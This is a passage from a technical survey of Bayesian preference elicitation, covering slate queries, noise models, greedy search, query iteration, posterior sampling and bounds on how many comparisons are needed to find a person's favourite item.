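Viappiani and Boutilier use this fact to solve the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant points to door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Treat the doors as three items, with a utility of 1 for the car and 0 for a goat. By opening door 3, the host in effect answers the question "door 2 or door 3?" in favour of door 2. The slate of doors 2 and 3 contains the car with probability 2/3, so its EUS is 2/3, and no other pair does better. That slate is therefore also a best question, and the best recommendation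 is the door preferred in the answer. The contestant should switch to door 2, which has the car with probability 2/3.

A matching theorem holds for minimax regret, which uses no probabilities. This approach scores a recommended slate by the largest possible gap in utility between the person's best item and the best option on the slate. The slate of k options that minimises this gap also minimises the maximum regret that can remain after the answer. In the five-item example, that slate is again x1 and x4. Asking about it leaves a maximum regret of at most 0.07 after either answer, compared with 0.10 for the "current solution" question about x4 and x5.

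### When errors have a constant probability

People make mistakes, so the theorem would be of limited use if it depended on perfect answers. Under the constant-error model, a person is still most likely to choose the best option on the slate, and chooses each of the others with the same smaller probability, β.

Step 1 of the proof doesn't depend on the response model. Step 2 needs a new argument, because the person may now not choose the best replacement. In EUS(T(S)), the large probability falls on the person's best replacement. In EPU(S), it falls on the replacement for their favourite option on the old slate, which may not be the best one. Every other replacement has probability β in both calculations. Putting the largest probability on the highest utility gives the highest average, so EUS(T(S)) is still at least EPU(S).

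However, the size of the slate now matters. In the five-item example, recommending x2 alone has an expected utility of 0.550. Adding x5 raises the EUS to 0.560 if the person never errs, but with β = 0.1 it lowers the EUS to 0.543, because the person sometimes takes x5 by mistake. So when two answers lead to the same replacement, filling the gap with another item may lower the EUS. The theorem still holds in a slightly weaker form: the slate with the highest EUS among all slates of *at most* k options is also a best question among them. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, credit an anonymous reviewer with noticing the problem and add that the original form holds if a slate can show the same option twice.

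### How much logistic noise can cost

Under the logistic model, the equivalence is only approximate. The possible error depends on how much utility a person loses by picking the wrong option from a slate.

Take two options whose utilities differ by z. The person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(z/τ)) and then loses z, so the expected loss is

δ(z) = z / (1 + exp(z/τ))

This loss is small when z is small, because a mistake loses little utility, and when z is large, because mistakes are rare. For example, with τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.005 when z = 0.01, 0.053 when z = 0.33, and 0.007 when z = 1.

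To find the maximum, write s = z/τ and set the derivative of δ to zero:

1 + exp(s) − s·exp(s) = 0, so (s − 1)·exp(s) = 1

Dividing both sides by e gives

(s − 1)·exp(s − 1) = 1/e

The Lambert function W maps y to the number v for which v·exp(v) = y. So s − 1 = W(1/e) ≈ 0.279, and the worst difference is z ≈ 1.279τ.

The loss at that point has a neat form. Since (s − 1)·exp(s) = 1, we have exp(s) = 1/(s − 1), and therefore 1 + exp(s) = s/(s − 1). Substituting this into δ gives

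maximum loss = τ·s / (s/(s − 1)) = τ(s − 1) = τ·W(1/e) ≈ 0.279τ

At the worst difference, the person picks the wrong option about 22% of the time.

For larger slates, the loss is greatest when one option is best and the other k − 1 are tied below it. The same calculation then gives a maximum of

Δ = τ·W((k − 1)/e)

which is 0.463τ for three options, 0.718τ for five and 1.10τ for ten. The system doesn't know the person's utility weights, but this doesn't change the bound. The expected loss is an average over possible weights, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

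Viappiani and Boutilier note that if two options differed in utility by exactly the bound, 0.279τ, the person would pick the worse one 43% of the time. So the most a person can lose on average from mistakes in a pairwise comparison is a difference they can barely detect.

Typical losses in their databases were lower still. Over all pairs of the 187 student rentals, the average loss was 0.169 at τ = 1 (the bound is 0.279) and 0.009 at τ = 0.1 (the bound is 0.028). For the 506 Boston housing records, the average loss at τ = 0.1 was 0.003, and the worst pair's loss was 0.021.

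The bound on mistakes leads to a bound on questions. Let Q be the best question of at most k options under logistic noise, and replace its options as before to get T(Q):

1. If the person could choose from T(Q) without error, its EUS would be at least EPU(Q), by the argument of step 2.
2. Mistakes reduce that EUS by at most Δ, so the actual EUS of T(Q) is at least EPU(Q) − Δ.
3. The slate with the highest EUS does at least as well as T(Q), and its EPU is at least its EUS.

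So a system that asks about the slate with the highest EUS loses at most Δ compared with the best possible question.

Astudillo and colleagues prove a related guarantee for a simpler procedure, in which the system ignores the respondent's mistakes when it builds the slate and allows for them only when it interprets the answer. The noiseless EUS of that slate equals the EPU of the best question when the respondent makes no mistakes. Under logistic noise, mistakes lower the EPU by at most Δ, so the slate's EPU is within Δ of the best EPU possible without mistakes. The procedure is useful in practice because noiseless EUS is easier to optimise.

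### The five items under noise

The next table gives EUS and EVOI for all ten pairs under three kinds of noise.

| Pair | EUS, β = 0.1 | EVOI, β = 0.1 | EUS, τ = 0.1 | EVOI, τ = 0.1 | EUS, τ = 1 | EVOI, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.636 | 0.089 | 0.647 | 0.103 | 0.555 | 0.005 |
| x1, x3 | 0.506 | 0.049 | 0.502 | 0.047 | 0.454 | 0.000 |
| x1, x4 | 0.641 | 0.091 | 0.662 | 0.112 | 0.544 | 0.010 |
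| x1, x5 | 0.520 | 0.068 | 0.517 | 0.056 | 0.467 | 0.000 |
| x2, x3 | 0.616 | 0.083 | 0.643 | 0.102 | 0.512 | 0.014 |
| x2, x4 | 0.558 | 0.078 | 0.546 | 0.034 | 0.527 | 0.000 |
| x2, x5 | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.542 | 0.054 | 0.486 | 0.000 |
| x3, x4 | 0.616 | 0.087 | 0.651 | 0.112 | 0.502 | 0.020 |
| x3, x5 | 0.483 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.100 | 0.406 | 0.003 |
| x4, x5 | 0.535 | 0.083 | 0.539 | 0.085 | 0.466 | 0.000 |

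With constant errors, x1 and x4 are still both the best slate and the best question. With mild logistic noise (τ = 0.1), they are still the best slate, but x3 and x4 are a slightly better question, with an EPU of 0.6622 against 0.6616. Even mild logistic noise therefore breaks the exact equivalence, though the difference is too small for a designer to notice.

At τ = 1, the best slate to recommend is x1 and x2, with an EUS of 0.555, but the best question is "x3 or x4?", with an EVOI of 0.020. Items x3 and x4 are the most extreme, so their utilities can differ by as much as 1, and large differences make answers more reliable. A person with w = 1 picks x4 over x3 73% of the time, but picks x2 over x1 only 63% of the time. The same large differences make x3 and x4 a riskier slate to recommend than x1 and x2, because a person who chooses the wrong item loses more utility. Items x1 and x2 also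 have the highest individual expected utilities, which fits the earlier result that showing the top k is best for someone who picks at random.

The failure occurs in step 2 of the proof. If the person picks x3, the system recommends x1, and if they pick x4, it recommends x2. Replacing each option with the resulting recommendation therefore turns the best question into the best slate. But the slate's EUS is only 0.555, below the question's EPU of 0.570, because a person choosing between x1 and x2 at this noise level often picks the wrong one.

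At τ = 1, the best question improves the expected recommendation by only 0.020. Asking "x1 or x2?" instead improves it by 0.005, so the loss is 0.015, or three-quarters of the possible gain. This is far below the bound of 0.279, but the bound is so loose that a system that asked nothing would also satisfy it, since it would lose only 0.020. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.028 and the best EVOI is 0.112, so the guarantee ensures at least three-quarters of the gain. The guarantee is useful only if τ is small compared with the improvement a question can bring.

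In this example, ignoring the noise when building the slate produces x1 and x4, whose EVOI at τ = 1 is 0.010, twice that of the slate with the highest noisy EUS.

### Several questions, wrong priors and other kinds of choice

The theorem concerns a single question followed by a recommendation. Boutilier's ring example, in which no single question about an outcome had any value, shows what this leaves out. For any one person, one of the six risky decisions in the ring has an expected utility of 0.95, its two neighbours have 0.5 and the other three have 0.05. The safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75.

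Slate queries avoid the complete failure in that example. If the user answers without errors and some item might be better than the current recommendation, a slate of the two has a higher EUS than the recommendation alone, so by the theorem the best question has a positive EVOI. In the ring, the slate of the safe decision and any risky one has an EUS of 1/6 × 0.95 + 5/6 × 0.75 = 0.783, so it is worth asking about.

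But a myopic system still does much worse than one that plans ahead. It asks the person to compare the safe decision with one risky decision at a time, and after three questions it has found the right decision only half the time, for an expected utility of 0.85. A planner first asks the person to compare two risky decisions on opposite sides of the ring. That question has an EVOI of zero, since the safe decision is still the best recommendation afterwards, but the answer narrows the six possibilities to three neighbouring ones. The planner then asks about the middle of these three and the safe decision and, if the person prefers the safe one, about the two outer ones. It always finds the right decision within three questions, for an expected utility of 0.95.

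The theorem also takes the prior as given. EUS and EPU are averages over the same distribution, so if that distribution is wrong, a slate can score highest on both measures and still be a poor one for the person. Suppose the prior in the five-item example spreads w evenly between 0.5 and 1, but the person's true w is 0.1. The best slate under this prior is x2 and x4, because one of them is the favourite at every w the prior allows. The person picks x2, the calculated expected regret is zero, and the system stops. The true regret is 0.405, because this person would much rather have x3.

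The guarantees also depend on the response model being right. The constant-error and logistic models both ignore where an option appears on the screen, but people often read a list from the top and stop at the first acceptable option. Viappiani and Boutilier leave models of this behaviour, called cascade models, for future work. The two researchers also assume that the person wants just one item. In a music playlist or a set of furniture, the value of one item depends on the others, so the utility of the best option on a slate is the wrong thing to maximise.

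## 2010 to 2020: greedy search and query iteration over hundreds of options

The best slate to recommend is also a best slate to ask about, so a system can choose its next question by maximising the expected utility of selection (EUS). But an exact search has to check every slate, and a shop with a thousand items and room for five on the screen has about eight trillion. In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier proposed two faster methods, greedy search and query iteration, which they analysed and tested at greater length in 2020. The computation each method needs grows in proportion to the number of items, N.

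### Diminishing returns

Greedy search builds a slate of k options one at a time. It starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds the option that raises EUS most.

This would be a poor way to choose things that are only valuable together, such as a left shoe and a right shoe. EUS avoids that problem because the person takes just one option. If answers are noiseless and a person has weights w, adding item a to slate S raises the slate's value to them by

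max(0, u(a; w) − utility of the best option in S)

If a larger slate contains everything in S, its best option is at least as good as the best in S, so adding a improves it by the same amount or less. This is true for every w, so it is also true of the average over the posterior. A function with such diminishing returns is submodular.

In the five-item example, x4 adds 0.159 to a slate of x1 alone but only 0.017 to a slate of x1 and x2, because x2 already suits people with a high w fairly well.

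### What greedy search guarantees

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that diminishing returns limit how far greedy search can fall short of the best result. Let OPT be the highest EUS of any slate of k options, and let S be the slate built so far.

1. Adding all k options of the best slate to S would give an EUS of at least OPT.
2. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from adding each of those k options to S sum to at least OPT − EUS(S).
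3. At least one of them therefore gains (OPT − EUS(S))/k or more, and greedy search picks the item with the largest gain.

So each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. If an empty slate is worth zero and no item has a negative expected utility, k steps leave a gap of at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT. The greedy slate therefore achieves at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the optimum. This is 75% for pairs and 70% for slates of three, and it never falls below 63%, however large k is.

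This guarantee is weak for choosing questions. In the five-item example, 75% of the best EUS is 0.505, less than the 0.550 that the system gets by recommending x2 without asking anything. The percentage also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change anyone's choices, but it makes the EUS of all slates nearly equal in percentage terms.

The same argument gives a more useful bound on the expected value of information (EVOI). The first greedy step reaches the highest expected utility available under current beliefs, and each of the other k − 1 steps closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best slate. With noiseless answers, the greedy slate therefore achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) of the best possible EVOI. This is 50% for pairs and about 56% for slates of three, regardless of where the utility scale's zero is set.

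Greedy search often does much better than this. In the five-item example, it picks x2 and then x1, a pair with an EUS of 0.662 and an EVOI of 0.123. The best pair, x1 and x4, has an EUS of 0.674 and an EVOI of 0.124. Greedy search misses it because it can't drop x2 after picking it. It does worse on the four laptops, where it starts with one of the two compromise laptops and adds the specialised laptop that best complements it. That pair has an EUS of 0.8, while the two specialised laptops together have an EUS of 1.

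Noisy answers weaken the guarantee. Under the constant-error model, EUS still has diminishing returns, but an extra option can lower it. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore use a randomised greedy algorithm, whose slate achieves at least 1/e of the optimum (about 37%) on average over its random choices. Under the logistic model, EUS isn't submodular at all. The slate can still be built as if answers were noiseless, but mistakes then lower the guaranteed fraction by at most Δ/OPT, where Δ bounds the loss from logistic noise and OPT is the noiseless optimum. For pairs in the five-item example, the guaranteed fraction of EUS falls from 75% to 71% at τ = 0.1 and to 34% at τ = 1.

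Other researchers have used greedy search in different settings. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) applies it to algorithmic recourse, advising people how to change an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. The options on each slate are possible courses of action, and the 63% guarantee again assumes noiseless answers. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses the 1978 result to choose a batch of comparisons instead of the options within a single comparison. Its greedy rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, a measure of how varied the comparisons are. The paper notes that high coverage doesn't guarantee that the resulting model will generalise well.

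### Lazy evaluation

Diminishing returns also let greedy search skip many calculations. An item's gain never increases as the slate grows, so a gain computed in an earlier round is an upper limit on the current gain. The system sorts the items by their old gains and recomputes them from the top. It stops once the next old gain is below the best new one, because no item further down can have a larger gain.

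The table shows this for a slate of three in the five-item example.

| Item | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | **0.550** | on the slate | on the slate |
| x1 | 0.515 | **0.112** | on the slate |
| x4 | 0.500 | 0.017 | **0.017** |
| x5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | skipped |
| x3 | 0.375 | 0.104 | 0.006 |

In round 3, the system first recomputes the gain of x3, which has dropped from 0.104 to 0.006. It then recomputes the gain of x4, which is 0.017. The old gain of x5 was 0.010, so the system can add x4 without recomputing the gain of x5.

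Lazy evaluation saves no computation in round 2 here, because the old gains are the items' full expected utilities, which are far above what any item adds to a slate that already contains x2. For pairs, it helps only if many items have very low expected utilities. It helps more with larger slates. On the 187 student rentals, going from two options to seven raised the time for greedy search from 0.06 to 0.09 seconds, although k² grows twelvefold.

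### Query iteration

Query iteration starts with a complete slate and improves all its options at once. It turns the replacement step from the proof of the equivalence theorem into an algorithm:

1. Start with any slate of k options.
2. For each option, work out the posterior that would follow if the person picked it, and find the item with the highest expected utility under that posterior.
3. Replace each option with the item found for it.
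4. Repeat from step 2 until EUS stops rising.

Each round in effect groups the possible utility functions by which of the k options each gives the highest value, then finds the best single item for each group. Here is the calculation for the five-item example, starting from x1 and x3, the worst of the ten questions.

| Slate | EUS | Person picks | Range of w | Average w | Best item then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
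| x1, x3 | 0.521 | x1 | 0.167 to 1 | 0.583 | x2 |
| | | x3 | 0 to 0.167 | 0.083 | x3 |
| x2, x3 | 0.654 | x2 | 0.379 to 1 | 0.690 | x4 |
| | | x3 | 0 to 0.379 | 0.190 | x1 |
| x1, x4 | 0.674 | x1 | 0 to 0.511 | 0.256 | x1 |
| | | x4 | 0.511 to 1 | 0.756 | x4 |

The third round changes nothing, so the system asks "x1 or x4?", which is the best question. All ten possible starting pairs lead to this slate within two rounds.

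With noiseless answers, a replacement can't lower EUS, and the number of slates is finite, so the procedure always stops. Viappiani and Boutilier give no theoretical limit on the number of rounds but found that it stops very quickly in practice. In larger problems, the final slate can depend on the starting slate and may not be the best one. Under logistic noise, a replacement can make the slate worse, but by at most Δ.

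### The one-item trap

Sometimes every answer to a question leads to the same recommendation. The procedure then replaces all k options with that one item, the current best recommendation, and repeating it doesn't change the slate. This slate has an EVOI of zero because the user has only one option to choose.

In Boutilier's ring of outcomes, for example, query iteration might start with two risky decisions on opposite sides of the ring. The safe decision is then the best recommendation whichever option the person chooses, so query iteration replaces both options with the safe decision and stops.

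This trap determines the worst-case guarantee. When query iteration stops, the slate's EUS is at least the expected utility of the best single item. If utilities aren't negative, the best slate's EUS is at most k times that item's expected utility, since the best of k options can't be worth more than their sum. Query iteration therefore achieves at least 1/k of the optimum, or 50% for pairs. The one-item slate can be exactly this bad when, for example, one item is worth 1 to half of all users and 0 to the rest, and a second item is worth 1 to the rest and 0 to the first half. Either item alone has an expected utility of 0.5, and the pair has an EUS of 1.

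The system can avoid the trap by choosing a better starting slate. It begins with the current best recommendation, samples a utility function from the posterior, and adds the item that is best under that function. If that item is no better than the options already on the slate, it samples again. Each added item is then the favourite of some plausible user, so the starting slate has a higher EUS than the best single item. Query iteration never lowers EUS when answers are noiseless, so the final slate also has a higher EUS than the best single item, and the final question has a positive EVOI.

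In the five-item example, the starting slate is x2 paired with x1, x3 or x4, and each pair leads to the best slate in one round. In general, though, a positive EVOI can be very small. Sampling can also be slow when one item is best under almost every utility function, so a practical system caps the number of draws and accepts a smaller slate if they all fail.

Query iteration can also start from the greedy slate, in which case it keeps the greedy guarantee and may improve the slate. In the five-item example, it changes the greedy pair, x1 and x2, to x1 and x4.

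### Running times

Greedy search for a slate of k options from N items evaluates the EUS of about N × k slates. With m particles, each evaluation takes up to k × m steps. A round of query iteration finds the best of the N items for each of the k answers, which takes N × k × m steps. An exact search checks each set of k options once, regardless of order, which divides its number of steps by k! (6 for slates of three). The last column below gives the time to choose a slate of three from a thousand items, with 500 particles and a billion steps per second.

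| Method | Number of steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the highest EVOI | N^(k+1)·k·m / k! | almost 3 days |
| Exact search for the highest EUS | N^k·k·m / k! | about 4 minutes |
| Greedy search | N·k²·m | 0.0045 seconds |
| Query iteration, per round | N·k·m | 0.0015 seconds |

Query iteration has a further advantage when utility is linear, because it can score every item with the average weights after each answer. Greedy search still has to go through all the particles for every candidate slate.

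No comparable shortcut is known for finding the exact best slate. Price and Messinger showed that the noiseless problem is NP-complete as k grows, which means it has no known efficient general algorithm. Viappiani and Boutilier treat k as a small constant, since few screens fit more than a handful of options.

Their measured times, in seconds, show the same pattern. Query iteration here starts from sampled utility functions.

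| Items | Slate size | Exact EUS | Greedy | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 81 | 5 | 289 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 187 | 2 | 2.55 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 187 | 3 | 98 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 506 | 2 | 41 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 506 | 7 | not run | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The equivalence theorem accounts for only a small part of the speedup. In Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 timings, where every method ran slower, searching the 187 rentals took 30 minutes for the highest EVOI, 7 minutes for the highest EUS, and one second with greedy search.

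A designer choosing pairs from a small database may not need either shortcut. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024), which evaluates all pairs before every question, points out that in many realistic settings the computing time is trivial compared with the time a person takes to answer. An exact search of the rentals takes 2.55 seconds, which is arguably trivial by that standard, but the search of 506 items takes 41 seconds, which is not.

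### Simulations with up to 506 items

Fast methods are useful only if their questions lead to good recommendations. Viappiani and Boutilier tested this in 2020 on three databases:

- 81 artificial items, covering every combination of four features with three values each
- 187 student rentals with ten features
- 506 records from the Boston housing dataset with 14 features

Each experiment used 20 to 50 simulated users with random utility weights. In every round the system showed a slate, the user picked an option, and the researchers calculated the regret of the item the system would then recommend. The prior was correct because the researchers had drawn the users' weights from it. The results therefore show how well the search methods work when the rest of the model is right.

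With noiseless pairwise comparisons on the rentals, greedy search did almost as well as exact search. Both found the best rental after roughly 10 to 15 questions. Query iteration reduced regret somewhat more slowly, and it worked slightly better when started from sampled utility functions than from random items.

With slates of five and normally distributed weights, the gap was smaller, and query iteration from sampled functions was almost as good as greedy search. Viappiani and Boutilier think that an informative prior steers the sampling towards promising slates. They also tried slates of the three items with the highest expected utilities, which did poorly in the early rounds but eventually caught up with query iteration.

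They then added logistic noise and used slates of three on the rentals. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed to find the best rental.

| Noise scale | Greedy | Query iteration |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | 5 | 8 |
| τ = 0.2 | 12 | 10 |

Greedy search was faster with little noise and slightly slower with more. It built its slates as if answers were noiseless, and other experiments showed no advantage in allowing for noise when building them. Noise also made very large slates counterproductive. On the rentals, the EUS of greedy slates peaked at eight options and then declined, because each extra option is another that the person might choose by mistake.

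Greedy search clearly failed in only one test, which used the Boston records and pairwise comparisons with τ = 0.2. It usually found the best item, but in a few runs it kept recommending a worse one, so its average regret was still above zero after 30 questions. Query iteration from sampled functions performed well in the same test. With τ = 0.05, all the methods had little or no regret after ten questions.

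The cause is unclear. One difference is that greedy search always puts the current best recommendation on the slate, while query iteration can replace it and starts from a new random sample each time. With only 20 simulated users, a few unlucky runs could produce this result, so it is weak evidence that query iteration is generally more robust. The result still shows that a worst-case guarantee for each question doesn't ensure that a series of questions will find the best item. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that the guarantees may not be enough in practice.

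### The cost of regenerating particles

The times for choosing a question do not include updating the posterior, where most of the work was drawing new particles. The simulations needed a new set of 50,000 particles every four to eight questions, and each set took 30 to 60 seconds to draw.

The system drew them by slice sampling, which moves through the space of utility weights in random steps. Each step picks a random height below the posterior density at the current point, then looks for a new point where the density exceeds that height. This can take several attempts, each of which requires computing the probability of every answer the person has given so far.

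Regenerating the particles took an average of about 4 to 15 seconds per question, while choosing a pair took 0.06 seconds or less, so the speed difference between greedy search and query iteration hardly mattered. Over a session of 10 to 15 questions, a person could wait between half a minute and three minutes in total for new particles.

Researchers who teach robots from human comparisons have met the same problem. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that optimising each question and sampling a new posterior every time may be too slow while a person waits. It instead chooses several questions from one posterior and asks them as a batch. This requires sampling only once per batch, but the later questions in a batch can't depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

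### Replacing particles with bell curves

In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner (2010) gave each utility weight its own bell curve, described by a mean and a variance. After each answer, they updated these numbers with a formula instead of using particles.

The formula comes from TrueSkill, a system for rating players in online games. TrueSkill treats a team's strength as the sum of its players' skills and adjusts its estimates of those skills after every match. In Guo and Sanner's version, an item is a team, its features are the players, and the person's answer is the result of the match. Features that both items share cancel out, so the answer doesn't affect their weights.

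The exact posterior becomes exponentially more complicated as answers accumulate, so after every answer the system replaces it with a separate bell curve for each weight, with approximately the same mean and variance. This keeps the calculation short but loses information about how the weights are related. For example, if a person prefers a cheap flat far from campus to an expensive one nearby, that is evidence about price and distance together, but separate bell curves can only record it as a change to each weight on its own. Guo and Sanner call treating the weights as independent a strong assumption, but report that their results changed little when the simulated users' weights were correlated.

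To score a pair of items, the system calculates how the bell curves would change after each possible answer: the person prefers the first item, prefers the second, or is indifferent. It then approximates the expected value of information (EVOI) by estimating how much the answer would reduce the largest expected loss from recommending the wrong item.

With 20 items, scoring all 190 pairs took 10.4 seconds. Scoring only the 19 pairs that include the current best recommendation took 1.0 second. This restriction resembles the first step of greedy search, and it barely reduced quality. After the second question, every pair the full search chose was one of those 19.

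Guo and Sanner also tested the restricted version on a dataset of 120 computers and on the Boston housing records, where the full search was too slow to run. They averaged the results over 20 runs and had the simulated users answer according to a different noise model from the one the system assumed. The restricted version was among the best methods on every dataset.

Each pair took about 0.055 seconds to score. If that held for 506 items, one question would take about 28 seconds even with the restriction, and Guo and Sanner say that users won't find a system useful if it needs more than a few seconds. Vendrov and colleagues consider both versions impractical for millions of items. But scoring a pair includes three updates of the posterior, so a single update takes about 0.02 seconds, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for regenerating particles. A designer could combine the two approaches by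 drawing new particles directly from the bell curves and using them for greedy search or query iteration. Both the update and the choice of question would then be fast, but the system would ignore how the weights are related.

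## 2011 to 2026: how many answers a large option set requires

Greedy search and query iteration choose a question from hundreds of items in hundredths of a second, but the person still has to answer it. The number of answers needed grows slowly with the number of options if the options share features, and at least proportionally if they don't.

### The counting bound

Suppose each of N items is equally likely to be the person's favourite, and the system must always find it. If the person answers t questions with k options each, there are at most k^t possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one recommendation, so k^t must be at least N:

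t ≥ log N / log k

Finding one item among N takes log₂(N) bits of information, and each choice among k options provides at most log₂(k) bits. The table gives the minimum number of questions.

| Items | Pairs | Slates of three | Slates of five | Slates of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

After ten pairwise comparisons, a system can make at most 1,024 different recommendations, so it finds the favourite among a million items at most about once in a thousand attempts.

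Larger slates require fewer questions but not necessarily less reading. For a million items, the person reads 40 options in 20 pairs, 45 in nine slates of five, or 60 in six slates of ten.

Ranking several options gives more information than choosing one, so fewer answers are needed. Five options have 120 possible orders, so three complete rankings of five could in principle single out one item in a million. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues had people sort one new option at a time into a growing list. This produced better models of utility than pairwise comparisons did, and users preferred it.

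Mistakes raise the minimum number of questions. If a person picks the wrong option in 10% of pairwise comparisons, whatever the options are, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information. Finding the person's favourite among a million items with near certainty then takes at least 38 questions, compared with 20 if the person makes no mistakes.

Accepting a near-best option lowers the minimum number of comparisons. If any of the person's top thousand items out of a million would do, the minimum falls from 20 comparisons to 10, because each recommendation suits a thousand times as many people. Similarly, *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that an approximate ranking of a whole set of options can be feasible when an exact one is not.

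An informative prior also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the favourite is among a thousand popular items, spread evenly across them, and the other 999,000 items share the remaining 10%. The uncertainty is then about 11.4 bits instead of 19.9, so the average number of questions could be as low as 12. People with unusual tastes would need about 23, because the questions are chosen to suit more common tastes.

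### Options that share no features

The counting bound assumes that every question can split the remaining candidates evenly. "Is your favourite among these 500,000 items?" could do that, but nobody could answer it. A slate query covers only the few options on the screen. If those options have nothing in common with the rest, the person's choice gives no information about the rest.

Without shared features or an informative prior, a comparison eliminates only the options that lose it. Every option except the best has to lose at least once, so finding the best of a million options requires 999,999 pairwise comparisons or 250,000 slates of five, even if the person never makes a mistake.

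With noisy answers, larger slates may not reduce the number of questions needed. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) analyses the logistic response model for options without features. Finding an option within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of (N/ε²) × ln(1/δ) questions, regardless of the slate size k. When options are nearly tied, picks are close to random, and a larger slate spreads those picks over more options, leaving less evidence about each. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves a similar result for ranking all N options, and shows that learning is m times faster if the person ranks their top m options on each slate.

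In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) tested how many answers a good choice of questions can save in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common method for structured decisions. People using this method judge how many times better one option is than another, and judging every pair of 15 options takes 105 answers.

The ALEC method starts with N comparisons that connect all the options, directly or through other options. It estimates a score for each option, then asks the person to compare the top-ranked option with the next-highest one they haven't yet compared it with. It then updates the ranking and repeats.

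The stopping rule depends on how precisely the answers determine the gap between two options. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek calculate this precision by treating each comparison as a one-ohm resistor connecting the two options compared. The variance of the estimated gap between any two options is proportional to the resistance between them. If only a chain of three comparisons connects them, the resistance is 3 ohms. If they have been compared directly, it is at most 1 ohm. Each additional route between them lowers the resistance.

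The person chooses a tolerance, such as accepting an option whose score is up to 5% below the best. For each rival, the system computes the posterior probability that it beats the leader by more than the tolerance. The system stops asking questions when these probabilities add up to 10% or less, or after 2N questions beyond the initial N. If the model is right, the probability that the leader falls outside the tolerance is at most this sum.

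Each row of the table shows the results of 1,000 simulated sessions. A noise level of 0.5 means a typical judgment is off by a factor of about 1.6.

| Options | Noise | Average extra questions | Maximum | Sessions stopped by the 10% rule | Of these, loss above 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 | 22 | 68% | 0.4% (0.1–1.3%) |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 | 22 | 51% | 1.8% (0.9–3.3%) |
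| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 | 22 | 36% | 7.6% (5.3–10.8%) |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 | 30 | 70% | 0.1% (0.0–0.8%) |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 | 30 | 49% | 3.5% (2.2–5.5%) |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 | 30 | 28% | 9.5% (6.6–13.5%) |

The rule saved 11% to 36% of the extra questions, or 8% to 24% of all questions, including the initial ones. The rate of excessive losses stayed below the stated 10% in every row, but at the highest noise level the intervals extend above it. When the researchers chose a prior that assumed less noise, the rate rose to 17–18% in the noisiest sessions. The sessions that reached the maximum number of questions never met the 10% criterion, and they make up almost three-quarters of the last row.

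These savings don't change how the method scales. For N options, it needs N comparisons before it can start adapting and allows up to 3N in total, or 45 comparisons for 15 options and 3,000 for 1,000.

### Options with features

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) showed how much shared features reduce the number of answers needed. They represented each option as a known point in d-dimensional space and the person as an unknown point, and assumed that the person prefers closer options. Their framework also covers linear utility.

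A pairwise comparison then reveals which side of a flat boundary the person is on. N options have about N²/2 such boundaries, which divide the space into roughly

N^(2d) / (2^d × d!)

regions, and each region corresponds to one possible ranking of all the options. Without features, there are N! possible rankings. For a thousand options, identifying a complete ranking takes at least about 8,500 correct comparisons without features, but the minimum is only about 170 with ten features. For large N, this minimum grows like 2d × log₂(N).

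Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to the minimum with a simple rule, which is never to ask a question whose answer follows from earlier ones:

1. Put the options in random order and add them to the ranking one at a time.
2. For each pair formed by the new option and an earlier one, check whether the boundary between them crosses the region where the person could still be.
3. If it does, ask the person. If it doesn't, fill in the answer.

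After the first k options, the remaining region is usually so small that a new boundary crosses it with probability at most a constant times d/k². The next option forms k new pairs, so it requires about d/k questions on average. Adding d/k for every k up to N gives a total proportional to d × log N. In simulations with 100 options and between one and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of questions.

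This guarantee is an average over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of options require at least N − 1 questions.

Adapting the questions to earlier answers is essential. Each region has at least d boundaries, and the system has to ask about all of them to identify the region exactly. With ten features, a random half of all possible pairs includes a given set of ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so a system that picks pairs at random has to ask about almost every pair.

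Wrong answers weaken these results. If repeating a question produces an independent answer each time, the system can take a majority vote, and the number of questions grows with (log N)² instead of log N. If the person gives the same wrong answer every time, the system has to settle the comparison indirectly, by asking how both options compare with others that probably lie between them.

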